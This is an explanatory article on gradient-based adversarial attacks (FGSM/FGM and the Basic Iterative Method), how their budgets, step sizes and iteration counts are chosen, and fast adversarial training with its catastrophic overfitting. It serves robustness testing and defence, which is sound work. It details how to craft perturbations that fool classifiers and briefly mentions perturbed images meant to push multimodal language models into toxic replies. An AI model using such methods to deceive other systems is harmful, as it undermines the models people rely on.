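# Fast Gradient, Basic Iterative and Virtual Adversarial attacks, and how their settings are chosen

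## What a gradient-based attack does and which settings it needs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, although a person sees no difference between the two. The pixel-by-pixel difference between them is the perturbation. Gradient-based attacks find perturbations by using the model's derivatives to work out which way to change each pixel. Three such attacks are the Fast Gradient Method, the Basic Iterative Method and the Virtual Adversarial Method. For each, the user chooses a few settings, such as how large the change may be and how many steps to take.

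Goyal and Chaudhari (2026), in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*, give two uses for attacks like these. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the finished model resists them. Testers also use adversarial examples that the model has never seen to measure its robustness. Research on these uses is no longer limited to image classifiers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, do both with models that answer questions about a picture in text, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with systems that detect network intrusions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, say that attack-based testing is still the dominant way to evaluate robustness. They would like an alternative,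 partly because the result depends on which attack, norm and configuration the tester picked.

### From an image to a loss, and back

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

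pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted label is the class with the largest probability.

The loss is a number that measures how far the prediction is from the correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if class one is correct and 2.41 if class three is correct.

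Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, the millions of internal numbers that define the network. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers and yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Each weight then moves a little way against its derivative:

w ← w − α ∇_w loss

The chain rule need not stop at the weights. Carried through to the input, with the weights held fixed, it yields ∇ₓ loss: one derivative per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. An attacker moves the pixels along this gradient, so the sign flips:

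x ← x + α ∇ₓ loss

Goyal and Chaudhari present the two updates side by side, and they are about as similar in code as they look on paper. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) uses one line to request the gradient with respect to the image and another to read that gradient after the ordinary backward pass.

Random noise is much less effective than a perturbation computed from the gradient. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations found by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

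### The size limit

Without a limit on the perturbation the task is trivial, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. The attack is therefore a constrained problem. Write δ for the perturbation and ε for the budget, the largest perturbation allowed:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The attacker wants a wrong label, but labels change in jumps and have no useful derivative, so the attack uses the loss instead. A higher loss usually, but not always, means a wrong label. A correct class with probability 0.30 can still be the top prediction if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes, and the loss is then 1.20. The loss is only 0.71 when the correct class has probability 0.49, yet the prediction is wrong if another class has 0.51.

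The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. Take an image of three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and change it to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04), and its size depends on the norm:

- L∞, the largest single change, gives 0.04.
- L2, the Euclidean length, gives √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes, gives 0.07.

An L∞ limit lets every pixel change a little. An L1 limit caps the total change across all pixels, so a large change to one leaves less for the others, and the perturbations tend to be sparser.

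Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write the same budget either on that scale or on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8 out of 255 is about 0.031 on the second scale. The three-pixel perturbation above breaks that limit because it moves the third pixel by 0.04. Projection, or clipping, moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. In this example, it changes the third pixel from 0.76 to about 0.769 and leaves the other two where they are.

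Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean (L2) length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the L∞ budget is 4/255.

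These thresholds are conventions, chosen on the idea that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an L∞ budget of 0.5 is a hard ceiling, because it is enough to turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. They also concede that limits of this kind match real threats badly. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, is not bound by a per-pixel limit. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model which fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

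### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label by raising the loss for the correct one, as in the formula above. A targeted attack picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t instead. If the model writes text, the target can be a whole sentence. Malik and colleagues also test perturbed images meant to make the model give toxic replies. Carlini and colleagues note that running a targeted attack for each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses, even though an untargeted attack should be easier because any error will do.

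Computing ∇ₓ loss requires the model's weights, so gradient-based attacks are white-box attacks, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as attacks with full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it to learn how well the model withstands the worst case.

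An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can still use gradients from another model. Adversarial examples made on this source model often work on the target as well, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer from the start, but it was very uneven. When they tried digits that defeated one small network on five others, the error ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

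### Fixed budget or smallest perturbation

Researchers use attacks to answer two different questions, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort the attacks themselves accordingly. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the perturbation within it that does the most damage. Over a whole test set this gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under that attack and that budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks, for each image, for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

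minimise ‖δ‖ subject to a wrong label for x + δ

The usual summary is the median over all images, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

If the size of the smallest successful perturbation is known for every image, robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which that size is larger than ε. Finding those sizes with fixed-budget attacks takes many runs, one for each value of ε. Inkawhich does a coarse version of this with the one-step fast gradient attack on a small digit classifier. Accuracy is 98.7% with no attack, 96.3% at ε = 0.05, 77.9% at 0.15, 55.8% at 0.20 and 16.5% at 0.30. Testing only at 0.05 would have made the model seem robust.

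Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", began the work on deep networks by looking for the smallest perturbation r that would give x + r a chosen label l. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched for the constant c that gave the smallest successful change. This worked reliably but slowly, because every image needed a full optimisation for each c. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced their one-step method as a faster replacement in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

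### Why a failed attack proves little

The settings of an attack do two different jobs. The norm, the budget ε and the choice between targeted and untargeted belong to the threat model: change one of them and the tester is measuring something else. The rest only govern how well the attack searches. An iterative attack computes the gradient at the current point, moves by a step size α, projects back into the allowed region if it has left it, and repeats this for an iteration count T. The user also chooses where to start, how often to restart from somewhere new, and which loss to climb. A real attacker is free to pick the best values for all of these. Carlini and colleagues remark that there are few reasonable threat models in which someone can compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. (In the one-step attack a single number serves as both budget and step size, which makes the two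 easy to confuse.)

Poor search settings can only make a model look more robust than it is. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack tries only a few of these perturbations. If one of them causes an error, the model is certainly vulnerable at that input, but if none does, the attack may have missed one that would. For example, if 60 of 100 images withstand every perturbation within the budget and an attack fools the model on 25 of the other 40, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 75% when the true figure is 60%. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and poor settings make that bound looser.

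Computing a model's true robustness is rarely practical. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes exact computation infeasible at scale. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, especially if the model wasn't trained for certification. The remaining option is to attack the model, and Croce and colleagues say that the choice of step size and number of iterations can make a model look more robust than it is.

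This has happened often. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. They found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Not all of the drop is due to step sizes and iteration counts, because their set also includes other losses and kinds of attack.

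One of their cases shows how an attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, which makes all the coefficients so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predicted label, so the true robustness stays the same. Croce and Hein tried this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. After the division, a 100-step attack that had been ineffective gave a far more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

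The problem persists with newer models. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence that combines several random views of each image, and tests how the measured robustness depends on the number of attack restarts. Accuracy fell with each increase, from one restart to two, four and eight. Between one restart and eight, it dropped from 85.2% to 54.9% on a set of pet photographs and from 57.6% to 37.8% on a set of textures.

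## The Fast Gradient Method: one step of a chosen size

The Fast Gradient Method (FGM) computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and then changes the image in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the slow search of the earlier attack by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels within the budget. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so one gradient is enough to find the most damaging perturbation. For a real network this is only an approximation, and most of the method's failures occur where it is poor.

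### Deriving the step

Write g for ∇ₓ loss at the original image. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g · δ

where g · δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ over all n pixels. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g · δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The answer depends on the norm.

Under L∞, each pixel has its own allowance of ε, whatever the other pixels do. Each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when the pixel uses its whole allowance in the direction of its own derivative, which gives

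δ = ε · sign(g)

where the sign is +1, −1 or, for a derivative of exactly zero, 0. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the form that Goodfellow and colleagues published. The linear term rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Under L2, the pixels share one budget. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the one with the largest product with g points in the same direction as g, so

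δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the linear term rises by ε‖g‖₂. Chan (2020) derives both forms in this way in a set of university lecture notes.

L1 also limits the pixels' combined change, this time by capping the sum of their absolute changes at ε. Each unit of change to pixel i can raise the linear term by |gᵢ|, so the best attack changes only the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. It moves that pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative, which raises the linear term by ε times the largest absolute derivative.

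A single formula covers all three cases. For any norm Lp with p ≥ 1, eliegoudout, in *FGM and PGD: fix L1 and extend to Lp*, gives the best change to pixel i as

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q/p), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2, this is the normalised gradient. As p grows, the exponent q/p shrinks to zero and only the sign of each derivative remains. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound, and in the limit only the pixel with the largest derivative changes.

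The size of the gradient does not affect any of these steps, so the perturbation would be the same if every derivative were a thousand times smaller. The step fails only when the computer rounds the derivatives to zero, as happened with the overconfident CIFAR-10 model in the previous section.

The names vary between software libraries. In Foolbox, FGM means the L2 version and FGSM means the L∞ version, but *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) uses FGSM for all the norms.

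### A worked example

Take a classifier with two classes and a single logit z. It predicts the first class when z is positive and the second when z is negative. For some three-pixel image of the first class, z is 0.6 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, −1, 0.5). Raising the loss here is the same as lowering z, so each attack moves against this gradient. With ε = 0.2, and assuming that the model is exactly linear and that every pixel has room to move, the results are:

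| Rule | Perturbation | Fall in z | New z |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: sign of the gradient | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| L2: gradient divided by its L2 norm | (−0.175, 0.087, −0.044) | 0.458 | 0.142 |
| Exact L1: largest derivative only | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient divided by its L1 norm | (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the L∞ attack changes the predicted class. It succeeds because an L∞ budget of 0.2 allows much more change than the other attacks' budgets, not because it is a better attack. Its perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.35 and an L1 size of 0.6.

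The last row is a rule that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, applied for years. Nicolae and colleagues adapted the L2 rule to L1 by dividing the gradient by its L1 norm. The resulting perturbation has the right L1 size but spreads the budget over pixels that matter less. A user of the library (ego-thales, in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*) used Hölder's inequality to show that changing one coordinate always gains at least as much for the same budget. The maintainers adopted the exact rule in *ART 1.18.0*, so L1 results from earlier versions come from a weaker attack than people running it probably intended.

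The exact rule has a flaw too, because it ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. Suppose the first pixel in the example starts at 0.1. It can fall by only 0.1, so clipping the one-pixel step leaves half the budget unused, and z falls by 0.2. Using the other half on the second pixel would make z fall by 0.3 in total. Croce and Hein (2021) show that L1 attacks which ignore the pixel range are suboptimal for this reason. Using an attack that accounts for the range, they found that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness.

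### The 2014 results and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A one-layer softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

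These figures are of historical interest and are hard to compare with later ones. A budget of 0.25 is very large by the standards for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images before the attack, so their budget of 0.1 isn't on the same scale as one of 8/255.

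"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial examples exist because models are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. In a linear model with output w · x, the sign perturbation changes the output by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ limit on each value stays the same as images get larger, but the effect on the output grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255 give a change of about 4.8. If each value is instead raised or lowered by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is only about 0.09 (for weights of roughly equal size), which is why random noise does so little damage.

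Designers build deep networks from nearly linear components because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks linear enough to have the same weakness. When they moved a digit step by step along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over wide, unbroken ranges of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

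*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear assumption behind this argument. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to another. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed within one if the linear assumption held exactly. FGSM directions also tended to cross more regions per unit of distance than random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks on one dataset.

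The approximation would still be fine if the many regions had almost the same slope. To check this, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%.

That is strong evidence against the assumption as stated. FGSM can still succeed, because it needs much less than constant gradients. The loss rises if the dot product of the gradient and the step is positive on average along the way, even when the gradient's size and many of its signs change. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε. But the result does undermine the idea that one gradient is enough to find the worst perturbation in the budget. If the gradient changes that much along the way, an attack that recomputes it should do better.

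### One number for both step and budget

In FGSM, ε is both the limit on each pixel's change and the step size, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε unless it reaches the end of its range. The attack therefore tries only one point, at a corner of the allowed region, and does not test any closer to the original image.

Increasing ε allows larger perturbations, but it also moves the test point farther from where the attack computes the gradient, which can make the attack less effective. Measured accuracy can therefore rise with ε, although true robust accuracy cannot, since every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, against a targeted version of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.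 With ε on a scale from 0 to 255, accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. So the model misclassified at least 2.3% of the images at ε = 8 but classified them correctly at 16.

A tester can avoid this by fixing the budget, trying several smaller step sizes within it, and counting the attack as successful if any of them works. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has an option that increases the step size until the label changes or the step reaches a maximum.

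*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the fullest account of how FGSM's effect depends on ε. It tests the attack against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε between 2 and 128 out of 255. An ε of 2 cut accuracy in half. Accuracy stayed at about that level up to ε = 32, then declined slowly to almost zero at 128.

The plateau could easily mislead someone who used only this attack. Roughly a third of the images seem to withstand a budget sixteen times larger than the one that fooled the model on the rest. But they don't really withstand it. In the ImageNet training study, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the least-likely-class step many times with a small step size, and at ε = 16 the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 was 0.7%. (The Basic Iterative Method also beat FGSM at budgets below 48.)

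The drop at the far end of the curve has a different cause. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM at large ε in effect adds heavy noise, which destroys the picture's content until people can't recognise it either. At that point the model's errors don't measure adversarial robustness, and in their later experiments they used only ε up to 16.

### Label leaking

Because FGSM costs only one extra gradient, it is an obvious choice for adversarial training, which needs fresh adversarial examples for every batch of images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

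½ loss(x, y) + ½ loss(x + ε · sign(g), y)

Training with FGSM examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. However, these tests used the same kind of attack as the training, and later work showed that this matters a lot.

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet, making half of the images in each batch adversarial. They drew a new ε at random for each adversarial image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value. When they trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack, accuracy under the same attack at ε = 8 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under the repeated version rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

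A classifier trained and tested with ordinary FGSM did suspiciously well on adversarial images. Its accuracy was 88.7% on adversarial images at ε = 8 but only 76.6% on clean images, so the attack appeared to make images easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient from the correct label, so the pattern of plus and minus signs it adds to the image depends on that label. Because this transformation is simple and predictable, they believe a network trained on enough examples learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model classifies the adversarial example correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because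 their perturbations are more varied.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but at its worst it affected only 79 of 10,000 test images. FGSM caused far more ordinary errors, so the leaking had gone unnoticed.

For testing, the remedy is to give FGSM the model's predicted label instead of the true one. Nicolae and colleagues made this the default in their toolbox and advise users not to supply true labels for untargeted attacks. Training on FGSM with predicted labels isn't very useful. In a comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, a network trained this way was 40.9% accurate under FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. They recommend training with a step towards a random or least likely class.

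Label leaking also gives testers a simple check. If accuracy is higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, the attack is faulty.

### Catastrophic overfitting

For several years most researchers thought one-step training was not worth pursuing. The standard alternative was to train against projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that takes small sign steps, usually from a random starting point. Taking seven or ten steps per image multiplies the computation needed for training.

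Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the one-step method with a small change. Their attack starts each pixel's perturbation at a random value between −ε and ε, takes one sign step of size α from there, and clips the result to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with different starting points and step sizes, then tested them with a 50-step PGD attack and 10 random restarts:

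| Starting perturbation | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Left over from the previous batch | ε | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with the recommended setting, a random start and a step of 1.25ε, took about 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues describe the result as equal to PGD training, which slightly overstates it. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes.

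The two zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, while the network still resists the one-step attack it is training against. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the two collapsed networks are about as accurate on clean images as the others.

Wong and colleagues thought the starting point makes so much difference because it varies the perturbations used in training. Plain FGSM either changes a pixel by exactly ε in one direction or the other or leaves it unchanged, so the network trains without any intermediate changes and overfits to this narrow set of perturbations. With a random start and α = ε, about half the pixels change by the full ε and the rest by less. The share that change by the full ε rises to about 63% with α = 1.25ε and 100% with α = 2ε, which fits the collapse in the last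 row.

The length of the perturbation is an equally good explanation. With a random start, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.82ε for α = ε, 0.89ε for α = 1.25ε, and the full ε for α = 2ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the length is what matters, because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. To separate the two explanations, they modified ten-step PGD training to remove the variety. The networks reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal ten-step training, so variety doesn't seem to be necessary. They also showed that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger ε, as one would expect if the collapse comes from stepping too far.

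*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that the random start helps mainly by letting the network recover from collapse. In its experiment, a network was trained using plain FGSM with no random start, but training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Training with the random start, but without switching to PGD, collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, likewise found that the random start only postponed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. The good results of Wong and colleagues therefore depended partly on their short training runs.

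### Later fixes and the position in 2026

Since then researchers have proposed many ways to keep one-step training from collapsing. *SORA* (2026) sorts them into families, including methods that add randomness and methods that adapt the attack's step size during training. One adaptive method sets a separate step size for each image according to how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at the clean and perturbed images close to each other, so that the single step remains reliable.

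N-FGSM instead uses more noise. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), it draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and adjusts the step size to match. It also omits the clipping, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), so the training examples can lie outside the budget that the tester later enforces. An attack would break the rules by doing this, but developers can train on any examples that work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a noise-free solution that relies on the choice of Lp norm.

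The collapse still has no agreed explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse a network has almost completely lost the features it used for several classes at once. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network respond in a fixed way, with the one-step perturbation acting as the trigger. This is similar to label leaking, where the network also learns to recognise the attack.

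*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved the weights many times during the collapse. The sharp drop took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the training attack and the direction that PGD found fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The single gradient no longer gave any useful information about where the network was vulnerable, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

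Accuracy under a slightly stronger attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% during the collapse, while the ten-step version was breaking the model. Anyone who had checked the network only with FGSM or three-step PGD would have concluded that it was becoming more robust.

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Moving from a running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so training does almost nothing to undo the drift. The running average stayed robust throughout, which suggested a repair that takes little compute. When validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the weights are replaced with their average. The repair is sensitive to timing. In one run, this threshold led to a final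 robust accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one pass later, after the average had also lost its robustness, and the final robust accuracy was 7.94%.

The repair does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan applies the repair to a one-step method with extra penalties that keep the logits for clean and perturbed images close. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets.

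Pan compares the result with about 20 other fast methods under AutoAttack, the tuning-free set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy is 37.3% for plain FGSM training, 43.1% with a random start, 47.8% for N-FGSM, 48.0% for GradAlign and 50.5% for Pan's method. The random-start figure varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Standard PGD training gets 44.3%, or 50.5% with weight averaging, so a one-step method can now match multi-step training on this test, though plain FGSM does not. Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on validation images, usually one from before the collapse.

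Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs would be consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The usual monitoring also missed the collapse of one run without the repair. That run's accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images after it had lost its robustness on the test images.

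## The Basic Iterative Method: many small clipped steps

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), introduced in "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" (Kurakin et al., 2016), replaces the single FGSM step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each. Each gradient only has to be accurate over the short distance α rather than the whole budget ε, so the attack can keep increasing the loss when the gradient changes along the way.

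### The loop

For an image x with correct label y, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image: x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Add α to every pixel with a positive derivative and subtract α from every pixel with a negative one.
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. Clip each pixel to the valid range, 0 to 255.
6. Return to line 2 until T steps are complete.

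As a formula, with both clips written as one function:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

The clip in line 4 enforces the budget ε. Without it, a pixel whose derivative kept the same sign would move by αT, however small ε was. The clip in line 5 keeps the result a valid image. Together, in either order, the clips restrict each pixel to an interval that depends on its starting value. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, but one that starts at 250 can only end between 242 and 255.

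It matters that the clipping happens after every step, not just once at the end. Suppose ε = 8 and, without per-step clipping, a pixel has drifted to 30 above its original value. The attack is then computing gradients at an image outside the budget. If that pixel's derivative changes sign, the pixel needs 22 steps of size 1 to get back within the budget.

### The 2016 settings and how far they reach

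Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. For the number of steps they used

T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" describes the number of steps as a heuristic choice, with enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed box but few enough to keep the computation manageable.

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps T | Farthest travel αT | Width of the box 2ε |
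|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 64 |

No pixel can move farther than αT. A pixel starts in the middle of its box, so it must move ε to reach an edge and 2ε to cross from one edge to the other. The 2016 rule lets pixels reach an edge, but it never makes αT more than 1.25ε, so they can't cross the box.

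This leaves few spare steps if the gradient changes sign. Each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so a pixel that takes k wrong steps can still reach the correct edge only if k is at most (T − ε)/2. That allows no wrong steps at ε = 4, one at ε = 8, and two at ε = 16 or 32. At ε = 8, a pixel that goes straight to the wrong edge has two steps left to move back, so it finishes 6 away from its original value, still on the wrong side.

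If αT is smaller than ε, the attack tests a smaller budget than the tester reports. With ε = 8, α = 1 and five steps, no pixel moves by more than 5. Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions*, ran into this problem when restricting PGD perturbations to a subspace of the possible pixel changes. Some standard step sizes never took the attack to the boundary, so the effective budget was well below ε, and Godfrey had to work out a step size that accounted for the subspace's dimension.

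### What the sign discards

Like FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method uses only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.000001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10.

One benefit is that αT means the same thing for every model and image. If the steps were proportional to the raw gradient, the distance covered would depend on the gradient's scale, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports varies even between iterations of a single attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler choice of step size as its reason for using sign steps. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks in their AttackBench comparison normalise or project the gradient, so that the step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

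The drawback is that the steps don't get shorter near a maximum. If the loss is highest when a pixel is 2.5 above its original value, steps of size α = 1 will move it back and forth between 2 and 3 above. More iterations won't help, but a smaller α would.

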